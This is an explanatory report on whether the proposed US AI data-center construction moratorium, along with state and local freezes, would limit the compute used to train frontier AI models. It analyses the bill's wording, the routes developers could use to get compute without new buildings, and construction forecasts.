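# Would halting US data-center construction cap the computing power used to train frontier AI?

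## The argument that fewer buildings mean less AI training

In 2026, US lawmakers and campaign groups proposed several versions of a construction freeze, a legal halt to building the data centers that run artificial intelligence. Some want lower electricity bills or cleaner air. Others want to slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Slowing AI this way depends on developers having less computing power for training if they cannot put up new buildings, and on their models improving more slowly as a result.

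### Data centers, chips and training

An AI data center is a building or campus that holds thousands of specialized chips and the electrical, cooling and network equipment they need. The industry measures a site's size in electrical power, because power limits how many chips the site can run. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute updated in November 2026, compares a gigawatt to the power used by roughly a million US homes. Building a site of that size takes about two years.

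Newer chips do more calculation with the same power, so analysts measure a site's capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e) as well as watts. A site's H100e figure is the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. One H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. The largest site Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has an estimated capacity of 1.5 million H100e. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

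Training is the computation that turns a blank model into a useful one. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written from inside the AI developer Anthropic, describes its two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions.

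Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. Training a frontier model takes around 10^26 FLOP, which Epoch AI calculates would take everyone on Earth about 400 million years at one calculation per second each. The 10^26 figure covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. Companies use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and models they never release. "Research compute" is the broader term for everything a developer uses for experiments, synthetic data and training, but not for serving users.

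### Who wants a freeze

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the best-known proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, in March 2026. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), presents the bill as a way to slow AI development and "give democracy a chance to catch up", though it also cites jobs, electricity prices and environmental damage. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, also wants a national halt, but its argument does not include slowing progress in AI capability. *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* calls for a time-bound halt so that states, towns and utility commissions can write protective rules. The institute sees a collective action problem that only the federal government can solve, because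 a new data center can raise bills across a whole service region and developers who meet resistance in one district sometimes move to a neighboring one.

Much of the later support also comes from concern about power and pollution. Representative Chellie Pingree spoke of energy costs, a strained grid and dirty air and water when House Democrats called for the bill's passage outside the Capitol in November, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). That same month, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to back a federal moratorium. His spokesperson said it should last until Congress guarantees "no rate increases", according to a Washington Examiner report carried on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. These motives matter for training compute because they determine when a freeze would end. Congress could meet Hawley's condition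 with an electricity law that doesn't restrict AI training.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a freeze as a brake on AI needs four premises:

1. A construction freeze stops new computing capacity from coming into use.
2. Training more capable frontier models requires new capacity.
3. No other source of computing power can replace the capacity that the freeze blocks.
4. With less training compute, AI capabilities grow more slowly.

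If all four are true, a freeze slows the growth of AI capability. Some opponents of the bill accept this reasoning but object to the result. Koopman and Frazier, for example, write in their newspaper commentary *The problem with pausing data centers* that "pausing data centers is pausing AI."

Whether premise 1 is true depends on how the law is written. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so if builders may finish sites they have already started, new capacity would keep coming online well after the law took effect.

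Frontier developers have used far more compute with each generation, which supports premise 2, but some recent evidence points the other way. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026), citing Kaplan's post, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. The Anthropic figure reportedly covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there pointed out that the claim is only about "most" models, so Anthropic's largest could have used more. So a developer can apparently reach or at least approach the frontier without a record-size run, though probably not in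 every case.

Premise 3 looks the most vulnerable, because it is a universal claim that a single good substitute would refute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so there is a lot of computing power outside the leading laboratories. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that substitutes would be partial or slow to arrive. That would be enough to show that a freeze slows training, but not that it sets a fixed limit.

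As for premise 4, more compute has consistently gone with better models, and few people in the field would dispute the general direction. How much a given loss of compute would slow progress is still an open question. If developers can find better algorithms quickly, losing a lot of compute may delay them only slightly.

### The "double-bank shot" objection

In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the group Public Knowledge, calls the moratorium "an attempted double-bank shot at AI safety" because Congress would regulate buildings in order to limit compute, and limit compute in order to hold back capability. Purser allows that a freeze might slow growth at the margins but expects much of the intended effect to be lost between these steps. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have worked fairly well because weapons programs need rare materials. Data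 centers need land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips, and of these only the most advanced chips are hard to get elsewhere. Purser therefore expects construction to move to friendlier countries and states. Purser also asks what Congress would do with any time it gained, and recommends governing the technology directly, for instance through a stronger federal institute that evaluates frontier models. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, similarly calls blocking construction "a tempting shortcut" that leaves the work of democratic oversight undone.

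An indirect measure like a construction halt can still work if developers can avoid little of its effect at each step between construction and training. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much computing power they could get from other sources, which has to be measured.

Replying to Purser in the first comment under the article, a reader argued that the bill may be useful for coalition building, because it introduces people who worry about jobs or the environment to the risks of AI while taking their own concerns seriously. The reader compared this to the movement for more housing, in which free-marketers and socialists work together despite disliking each other. This may be a good reason to introduce a bill, but it doesn't support the claim that fewer buildings mean less AI training. Purser had also worried that a progressive-led moratorium could turn AI safety into a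 "left" issue. Hawley's support since then is some evidence against that worry. It is weaker evidence for the reader's hope, because Hawley's stated condition concerns electricity rates.

Other proposals don't restrict buildings. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose having independent auditors verify how AI companies divide their computing power, then limiting the share that goes to research on new capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration driven by AI doing AI research) by a year. Perhaps the best practical argument for a building ban is that it would need far less access to the companies than this limit would, because an inspector can see a construction site from the road.

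### Four things "cap" can mean

People who say that a freeze would cap AI training may have any of four limits in mind. The narrowest is a limit on the FLOP used to train any single model. Another is a limit on the total compute that all developers use for training runs and experiments in a year. The largest run can grow even if the total does not. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could cancel dozens of experiments and use their chips for one record-breaking run.

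"Cap" can also loosely mean slower growth. Training runs would keep getting larger, but each new size would arrive later than it would without the freeze. Finally, "cap" can mean that models stop getting better. Many people who fear advanced AI would like this outcome, but it is by far the hardest to achieve with a building ban, because algorithms would also have to stop improving.

Even a construction freeze with no loopholes would limit only the amount of hardware, not the total FLOP used in a training run. A developer could double the size of a run by letting it continue for twice as long on the same hardware.

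### What determines the size of a training run

Five factors multiply together to give the compute of a run:

training compute = power × operations per joule × share given to the run × utilization × duration

Power here means the electrical power of all the AI computing capacity that a developer owns or rents (its fleet). A watt is one joule per second, so multiplying power by the peak number of operations per joule gives the fleet's peak speed. The share is the fraction of the fleet used for this training run. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve, which is always well below one because they spend time waiting for data and for each other.

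Epoch AI puts the capacity of Anthropic and Amazon's 1.1-gigawatt site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at roughly 700,000 H100e. That is about 7×10^20 operations a second at peak, or some 640 billion operations per joule. If a developer had only this site, gave half of it to one run, achieved 40% utilization and trained for 100 days, the run would use about 1.2×10^27 FLOP, more than twice the estimate for Grok 4. The developer could double that by building a second site and splitting it the same way, or by giving the run the whole of the first site.

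That second option is a substitution channel, meaning a way to get more training compute, or the same capability, without new construction. Each channel acts on a particular factor.

| Substitution channel | Factor it raises |
|---|---|
| Finishing projects already under way | Power |
| Converting crypto mines or factories | Power |
| Renting chips from other companies | Power |
| Moving a developer's own chips from inference to training | Share given to the run |
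| Linking several sites for one run | Share given to the run |
| Putting newer chips in existing halls | Operations per joule |
| Improving the software that coordinates the chips | Utilization |
| Training for longer | Duration |
| Finding more efficient algorithms | Algorithmic efficiency |
| Spending more computation when the model is used | None; it improves the finished model's results |

Algorithmic efficiency, which is separate from the five factors, describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines efficiency gains as ratios. A new method has a threefold compute-equivalent gain if the old method needs three times as much compute to reach the same performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all such gains since a base year. If a developer's algorithms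 become three times as efficient while its training compute stays flat, its effective compute triples.

Multiplying the two parts is a simplification, because they are not independent. Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many algorithmic improvements help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a technique gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a 4-fold gain at 10^25. If this is common, a freeze that limited the size of runs would also hold back some of the gains from better algorithms, which is a point in the freeze's favor.

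### Growth without a freeze

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Epoch AI still gave that rate in November 2026. Most of the compute figures are outsiders' estimates, and Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models is a reason to be less confident in the most recent part of the trend.

Only part of the growth comes from drawing more power. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and Epoch AI's data show training runs getting about 1.4 times as long each year. Dividing the fivefold yearly growth in computing power by 1.4 for each of these leaves about 2.6, which should be close to the yearly growth in the electrical power behind the largest runs if utilization has stayed about the same. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute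 for the electricity industry, forecast that this power will grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, with the largest runs drawing 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

If a freeze held the electrical power used for the largest training run constant, but developers kept installing newer chips and training for longer, training compute would still roughly double each year. However, runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027. After that, better chips alone would increase training compute by about 40% a year, provided the freeze allowed developers to install them.

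Even without a freeze, fivefold growth may not last. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of only about 2.5 a year, so training runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips. This was possible partly because the leading laboratories started with a small share of the world's computing power and have been taking more of it. Epoch AI notes that once they hold most of it, their growth will depend more directly on total chip production. An estimate that compares a freeze with indefinite fivefold growth would therefore overstate the freeze's effect.

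## What a construction freeze would forbid

Whether a freeze would stop new computing capacity from coming into use depends on what the law counts as construction and which buildings it counts as AI data centers. The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced on March 25, is broad on both points. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version (2026) on June 24, with the same wording in the sections that would have legal effect.

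### Which buildings the bill covers

Under the bill, an AI data center is "all the buildings, equipment, structures, and other stationary items, such as server racks" that meet three conditions:

1. They stand on a single site, or on sites that are "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected".
2. The same entity owns or operates them, or entities under common control do.
3. They meet either a test of use or a test of equipment. The use test covers anything that serves to develop or operate AI models "at scale". The equipment test covers facilities with a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts that can also deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack (a cabinet of servers), or that cool their hardware with liquid.

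The 20-megawatt size threshold is less than 2% of the power of Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, so every frontier training site exceeds it many times over. The use test has no threshold, and it covers some designs that the equipment test would miss. A server with eight H100 chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts. A developer could put one server in each rack, cool the hall with air and stay outside the equipment test at any size, but the use test would still apply because the site would be used to develop AI at scale.

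### What would have to stop, and for how long

From the day the bill became law, "the construction or upgrading of new or existing" AI data centers could not "commence or proceed". The word "proceed" makes this much stricter than an ordinary building moratorium. The bill has no grandfathering clause to exempt projects that had reached a set stage when the rule took effect, so crews would have to stop work on half-finished buildings. The words "upgrading" and "existing" extend the ban to retrofits of sites already running.

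The sponsors' descriptions are narrower. The bill's official title and the heading of its main section mention only new data centers. *Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, refers to the "construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects". *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a press release from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, describes a ban on new sites and on "the expansion of existing data centers". American courts generally follow the operative text over titles and press releases, but they look at headings when a word is unclear, and the bill does not define "upgrading".

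The freeze has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met certain conditions, and one of those laws would have to expressly end the freeze. The laws would have to ensure that the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release. They would also have to ensure that workers share in the economic gains from AI and include policies to prevent job displacement. Any data center built or upgraded afterward could not raise consumers' utility bills, harm the climate, or take subsidies. It would have to create union jobs, and the community would need the power to reject it.

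This last requirement probably matters more than the others. No Congress can bind a later one, so lawmakers could repeal the freeze without meeting any of the other conditions. But the freeze would continue until they did, and a president or a determined Senate minority could block the repeal. By contrast, the pause that Maine's legislature approved in April for data centers above 20 megawatts would have lasted 18 months, according to Construction Owners' *Maine Approves First-in-Nation AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

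The Secretary of Energy would publish a quarterly report on each AI data center, including its energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages and financing. To check compliance, the Secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites, and make future permits conditional on obeying the law. The reports would not have to include the number of chips at a site, the size of training runs, or the split between training and inference. Officials could therefore tell from the reports whether a site was drawing more power, but not whether its owner had doubled the compute used to train one model.

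The bill also sets no penalties. An inspector could report a crew found at work, but the bill doesn't designate anyone to bring a case. It would need both penalties and someone to enforce them to hold up against some of the world's richest companies.

### Strict, new-starts and permit freezes

On its face, the federal bill is a strict freeze, which stops new projects, work in progress, and upgrades of existing sites. A new-starts freeze lets builders finish projects they have already begun. A permit freeze is weaker still, because it withholds only certain new permits and lets projects that already have permits proceed. The three close very different sets of substitution channels, though headlines would describe them the same way.

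| Substitution channel | Strict freeze | New-starts freeze | Permit freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing projects under way | Closed | Open | Open for permitted projects |
| Putting newer chips in existing halls | Closed | Open, unless a retrofit counts as a new start | Open, unless the work needs a covered permit |
| Converting crypto mines or factories | Closed, if conversion counts as construction | Open only for conversions already begun | Open, unless the work needs a covered permit |
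| Linking several sites for one run | Open over existing cables; new equipment may count as an upgrade | Mostly open | Mostly open |
| Renting chips, or moving them from inference to training | Open | Open | Open |
| Better coordination software, longer runs, better algorithms, more computation at the time of use | Open | Open | Open |

The channels in the last two rows stay open under every form because none of them involves building anything. The federal bill would regulate construction and upgrades, but not how a company uses the machines it already has running. The bill itself would not stop a company from renting computers abroad either, although its ban on exporting chips to countries without comparable laws would limit how many new computers the company could find there.

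States and towns have moved faster than Congress. The law firm McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) reports that by August 2026, lawmakers had introduced moratorium bills in at least 15 states, New York had become the first state to impose a statewide moratorium, and more than 100 local governments had enacted bans or restrictions. It values the blocked or delayed projects at $64 billion. This figure doesn't measure lost computing power, because a developer may build a blocked project somewhere else.

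Some proposals don't fit neatly into any of the three forms. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia wants a statewide moratorium that would lift for individual projects that don't raise anyone's water or electricity bills, cause no pollution or noise, and involve no secrecy agreements or sweetheart deals, as Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports. A frontier developer with enough money could perhaps meet those terms and keep building, so the moratorium would limit AI training more by raising its cost than by forbidding construction.

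### Hard cases

The bill leaves "construction", "upgrading" and "at scale" undefined, and it does not expressly authorize the Secretary of Energy to define them by regulation. The department could publish guidance, but under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Courts would ultimately decide many of the cases below.

Replacing a failed server with an identical one is neither construction nor upgrading in ordinary English, so the operator could go ahead. The case is less clear if the manufacturer no longer sells that model and the replacement is twice as fast. Somebody would have to decide how much better a replacement can be before it counts as an upgrade. Without such a rule, an operator could modernize a whole hall by installing faster servers as the old ones fail.

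The most important case for training compute is swapping thousands of working chips for newer ones. The stronger reading is that the bill forbids this, because the ordinary meaning of "upgrading" covers a swap and the bill's definition of "data center" includes equipment as well as buildings. A company's lawyers would reply that the heading mentions only new data centers, that one of the bill's two lead sponsors described a ban on "expansion", and that a hall with the same walls and power supply has not expanded. With so much money at stake, the question would almost certainly go to court. Better software for the same chips appears to be allowed, because software isn't a stationary item.

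Suppose a company wants to put up two 19-megawatt buildings side by side, both with liquid cooling. Under the text, they count as a single 38-megawatt data center because the sites are adjacent and have one owner, so the company can't build them. Placing each building in a separate subsidiary wouldn't avoid the ban, because the rule on common control would still apply.

If the two buildings have unrelated owners, each falls below 20 megawatts and the equipment test doesn't apply. But the rule covers operators as well as owners, so it would again count the buildings as one if a single cloud company ran both. It is less clear whether an AI developer that only rents servers in both buildings "operates" them.

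Even if the buildings had separate owners and operators, each could meet the use test. At New Carlisle's ratio of computing capacity to power, 19 megawatts would support about 12,000 H100e. Running at 40% utilization for 100 days, they would perform about 4×10^25 operations, a little under half of what a frontier training run takes. Many people would call that "at scale", but the bill sets no numerical threshold. The use test may also exclude unfinished buildings, because it covers facilities that "are used" for AI and nobody is using them yet. A judge who wanted the law to work would probably read this as including intended use, but a more literal judge might let the owner finish construction.

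The phrase "otherwise connected sites" could also be read in two ways. Next to "contiguous" and "adjacent", it suggests a physical link between neighboring sites, such as a shared substation. A broader reading might include fiber-optic cables, in which case small buildings in different states could together count as one data center.

An ordinary cloud data center that draws 25 megawatts and cools its servers with liquid meets the equipment test, so it counts as an AI data center even if it runs only shopping sites and bank accounts and never runs an AI model. Taken literally, the rack test is just as easy to meet, because a facility of that size needs to be able to deliver 20 kilowatts to only "a single server rack". The law would not cover a 25-megawatt data center with air cooling, low-power racks and no AI work at scale.

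Finally, someone might build a gas plant next to a frozen data center. If the data center's owner also owns the plant, it could well count as part of the data center, because it is a structure on an adjacent site under common control and supplies power for operating AI models. A plant with an independent owner isn't under common control, so its construction could proceed, but the text doesn't settle whether connecting it to the data center would count as an upgrade. An independent plant adds no compute while the data center has all the power its chips can use. It could be valuable later, because a developer with a power supply ready when the freeze ended would have less left to build.

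### The complaint that the definition is too broad

Purser also objects in Asterisk that the bill covers far more than AI. Data centers also handle video streaming, retail and online banking, and Purser puts AI at only about a quarter of their workload in 2025. High-power racks are common in business and cloud facilities too. A freeze aimed at a few AI companies could therefore leave a bank or a hospital group short of new server space.

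A narrower definition would be easier to evade. If the law covered only buildings in use for AI, a developer could do the slow part of the work during the freeze, putting up the shell, power supply and cooling as a "cloud" facility, and install AI chips once the freeze ended. Power capacity and cooling pipes are also much easier to inspect than workloads, which an operator can change in an afternoon. The broad equipment test is therefore better for limiting training compute, though it would mostly burden people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Congress could reduce that burden by exempting operators who let inspectors confirm that a hall holds no AI chips, but the checks would have to continue for years.

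### The bill's progress in Congress

Neither chamber has voted on the bill. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Sanders introduced it, and LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) lists no other action. PolicySoup's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), lists no hearings or amendments. The House version went to the Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees. LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) lists 15 sponsors, all Democrats.

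In June, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) still said the bill was unlikely to pass because the Trump administration wanted faster construction. A week later, the committee was preparing to vote on other data-center energy legislation, and a moratorium was "not on the table", according to Siegel and Portuondo's *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026).

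In the November midterm elections, Democrats won a large majority in the House and took control of the Senate. Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which controls what reaches the floor, joined the November call for passage alongside two members-elect, Times Republican reported. Hawley, a Republican, included a call for a moratorium in a list of priorities he posted on X, according to the report on VoteWiser. Without a bill text, nobody can tell whether he wants a strict freeze or something much milder.

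The current bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new majorities could give the bills hearings and perhaps a floor vote in the House. Enacting them is much harder, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

A freeze that did pass would face a constitutional challenge. Amelia Davidson (2026) reported in E&E News in May that analysts consider the reach of federal power over data centers untested. The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, examined the question in a September report. According to Legis1's summary, Congress could probably regulate data-center construction directly through its power over interstate commerce, because lower courts have widely treated the internet as part of that commerce, but no court has ruled on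 data centers themselves.

The report also notes that Congress may not order state officials to act or refrain from acting. This favors forbidding the construction itself, as the bill does. With a permit freeze, Congress could withhold federal permits, but it couldn't simply order states and counties to stop issuing their own.

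## Projects already permitted or under construction

A data center goes through six stages before it does any computing. The developer secures land, arranges a grid connection or an on-site power plant, and obtains permits. Crews then break ground, the power comes on, and technicians install the chips. Lawmakers who want to exempt existing projects have to choose one of these stages as the cut-off, and that choice heavily affects how much capacity escapes the freeze.

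### The stages and the cut-off

Getting from buying land to delivering a data center can take more than four years, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Much of the rest is spent waiting for equipment and for a grid connection, which can take seven to ten years in some metropolitan areas. Manufacturers quote three to five years for one component that holds up delivery of large transformers. Companies with enough money shorten the wait by generating their own power and paying for equipment in advance. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

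Because the early stages cost little, many projects reach them and go no further. By June 2026, developers had asked US utilities to connect more than a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of large new loads. In April, the Texas grid operator alone was assessing requests for over 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. SemiAnalysis regards 311 gigawatts of data-center demand in Texas as phantom. Knuhtsen and colleagues start to take a project seriously once it has at least two of three things: secured land, a defined source of power, and approved permits.

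| Cut-off for the exemption | US capacity that could still open |
|---|---|
| Developer has requested a grid connection | More than 1,000 GW on paper, most of it speculative |
| Crews have broken ground | Roughly 25 GW due in 2027, plus projects already started for later years |
| Chips are installed | Nothing beyond what is already there |

The table leaves out the permit stage because permitted projects are hard to count. A single project may need a dozen approvals from different offices, and a developer can have most of them but still lack an essential one.

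A data center can also look finished long before it can run any chips. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a campus for the cloud company Nebius in four months. The shell went up quickly, but the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer, and the whole job took 10 or 11 months. A law that exempted only halls with working chips would have stopped this project even when the walls were up and chillers covered half the roof.

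### One project under New York's two rules

A New York executive order and a New York bill set different cut-offs for projects already in progress. Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026. It pauses discretionary environmental permits from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the pause doesn't affect applications the department had deemed complete before that date. The order also exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or specified research.

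New York's order is a fairly narrow permit freeze. It doesn't affect local permits, so a developer who needs only zoning and building approval from a town can proceed, even with a very large project. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* lists wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits among the state approvals the pause may affect. Most big campuses would probably need at least one of these, if only for their backup generators. The pause lasts until another state department finishes an environmental review, which Hochul expects to take about a year, though the order sets no deadline.

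The legislature had already passed its own bill, A11560, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on June 4. It would freeze data-center permits for 12 months, according to *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* (Dalban, 2026). Foley & Lardner gives its threshold as 20 megawatts. The law firm DLA Piper, in an analysis quoted by the trade publication Facilities Dive, says the bill exempts projects that "commenced construction on or before the effective date", along with renewals and modifications of existing approvals. DLA Piper says the executive order has "no such grandfathering mechanism". However, the order does protect some existing projects, based on the status of their paperwork rather than the progress of construction.

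Suppose a developer bought land in western New York in 2024 for a 200-megawatt campus, won the town's approval in 2025 and poured foundations in May 2026. In June it applied to the state for an air permit for its generators, and on July 14 officials were still waiting for missing documents. Under the executive order, the application goes on hold. Crews can keep working under the approvals they have, but the developer may end up with finished data halls and no permission to run the generators. Under the bill, the poured foundations would be enough for the state to process the application as usual.

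If the state deemed a project's application complete in June but construction has not started, the executive order lets the project go ahead. The bill would stop it unless the developer breaks ground before the law takes effect.

| The imagined project | Executive Order 62 | Bill A11560 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 MW, foundations poured, application incomplete | On hold | Exempt |
| 200 MW, bare land, application complete | Goes ahead | On hold |
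| 30 MW, bare land, application incomplete | Goes ahead, because it is under 50 MW | On hold |

The bill's cut-off is easier to exploit than that of Hochul's executive order, which took effect the day she signed it and left developers no time to complete their applications. The bill has no effective date until she signs it, so developers with a site and local approval have had since June to start digging. Courts could then have to decide how much digging counts as commencing construction. The executive order also raises unsettled legal questions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, including whether developers with existing approvals or large investments have "vested rights", meaning a legal right to finish under the old rules. The firm says it is uncertain whether these questions will lead to lawsuits.

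The bill was still on its way to Hochul's desk on December 2, when lawmakers rallied for her to sign it, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026). In September, Hughes's *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (2026) had listed it among the more than 750 bills the legislature had passed that session. If she signs it and leaves her order in place, a project might have to satisfy both tests.

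New York matters more as a precedent than as a source of computing power. Its grid operator's queue grew from six large projects totaling about 1 gigawatt in 2022 to 48 proposals totaling about 12 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but many of those may never be built. A frontier developer does use one site in the state, Lake Mariner, on the shore of Lake Ontario. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user and projects that the site will grow from about 110,000 H100e in May 2026 to 470,000 by March 2027. Whether the order affects that growth depends on which permits the later phases still need from the state.

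### How much is being built

SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts of US data-center capacity to come online in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. In November, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) attributed 33.8 gigawatts of that total to the firm's 20 largest state markets and reported that builders had started on about three-quarters of it, or some 25 gigawatts. It forecast another 62.2 gigawatts for 2028, most of which had not been started.

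These figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, which tracks more than 5,000 sites individually. The firm's analysts compare permits and utility filings with satellite photographs and count only the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overhead.

Other counts are much lower. In February, the data firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the data centers due to open worldwide in 2026 could face delays, because as much as 11 gigawatts of capacity showed no sign of construction. Bloomberg then reported that, by Sightline's count, about 12 gigawatts were expected in the United States in 2026 and only 5 were under construction. Within days, several outlets turned this into a claim that half of the year's data centers were canceled.

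Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline's count of active sites is far too low and that the missing projects were never realistic. They say satellite images show more than 5 gigawatts under construction by the two largest cloud companies alone, excluding anything outside developers are building for them. As for the missing projects, one company announced a 5-gigawatt "Data City" with 300 megawatts due in 2026, and satellite images have shown no physical progress since. Sightline was right that a project that takes at least a year to build couldn't open by December if it had no construction in February. But it was delayed only if someone had seriously planned to open it in 2026, and SemiAnalysis had forecast most such projects for 2028 or later.

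SemiAnalysis has the stronger case because it looks at the sites themselves. But it sells this data to investors and limits most of the detail to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check it. As evidence of reliability, the firm notes that over six months its forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% for data centers that large cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for those they lease. These small changes show that the forecast is stable, but not that it is accurate.

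The evidence for 2027 is better. The investor Brad Gerstner predicted that only about 25 gigawatts of data-center capacity would open worldwide that year, while SemiAnalysis was forecasting 43. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) responded to him with pictures of 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction, with more than 24 gigawatts due for delivery in 2027. Most were over halfway done and already had cooling and electrical equipment outside. Those 40 sites alone nearly reach Gerstner's total, and SemiAnalysis is tracking hundreds more. The firm has since raised its forecast to over 50 gigawatts.

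A freeze on new construction passed today would not affect most of the capacity due in 2027, but it would block most of what is planned for 2028. The blocked share would shrink while Congress debated. Data centers take 12 to 18 months to build, so one due in mid-2028 has to break ground between the start and the middle of 2027, and developers who expected a freeze would have good reason to start sooner.

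They would also fight hard for an exemption. Ontiveros and colleagues count just under $1 trillion of binding data-center leases signed so far in 2026. If a freeze stopped work on those buildings partway through, landlords and tenants would probably spend years in court over who should bear the loss.

### From gigawatts to computing power

OpenAI's fleet has about 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100e, or roughly 1.1 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, the 25 gigawatts already under construction for 2027 could power about 23 million H100e, and the full 38 gigawatts about 35 million. For comparison, the world's AI chips passed a total of 15 million H100e around the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

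The actual gain would be smaller, because not all of the new capacity is for AI. If half of the 25 gigawatts went to AI chips, they would provide around 11 million H100e. If a quarter did, which is the share of data-center work that Purser attributed to AI in 2025, they would provide about 6 million. The share in new buildings is almost certainly higher than a quarter, since demand for AI is driving the boom, but none of these forecasts gives an exact split.

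The conversion rate is also uncertain, partly because chips differ in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the computers at two of the largest sites, New Carlisle and Colossus 2, at about 1,037 and 946 megawatts respectively. Yet Colossus 2 has nearly twice the computing power because its chips do more per watt. Builders will fill halls that open in 2027 with even newer chips, so a rate of 1.1 kilowatts per H100e probably understates those halls' computing power. But Epoch AI also estimates that cooling and other overhead add 20–50% to the computers' own power, so dividing a site's total power by 1.1 kilowatts could overstate its computing capacity.

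### What 300 local moratoria delayed

*The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports that US towns, counties and states passed 173 data-center moratoria in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025. If local freezes had a large effect on the supply of computing power, that effect should have started to appear in construction forecasts by the autumn.

Maya Barkin of SemiAnalysis reviewed the affected projects one by one, and in September she and her colleagues estimated that restrictions covered areas with about 20 gigawatts of planned capacity, 1.5 gigawatts of which faced delay. By mid-October, more than 300 local moratoria covered areas with about 21 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware reports that only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. Those projects account for 11% of the capacity in those areas and about 6% of what SemiAnalysis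 expects to open nationwide in 2027.

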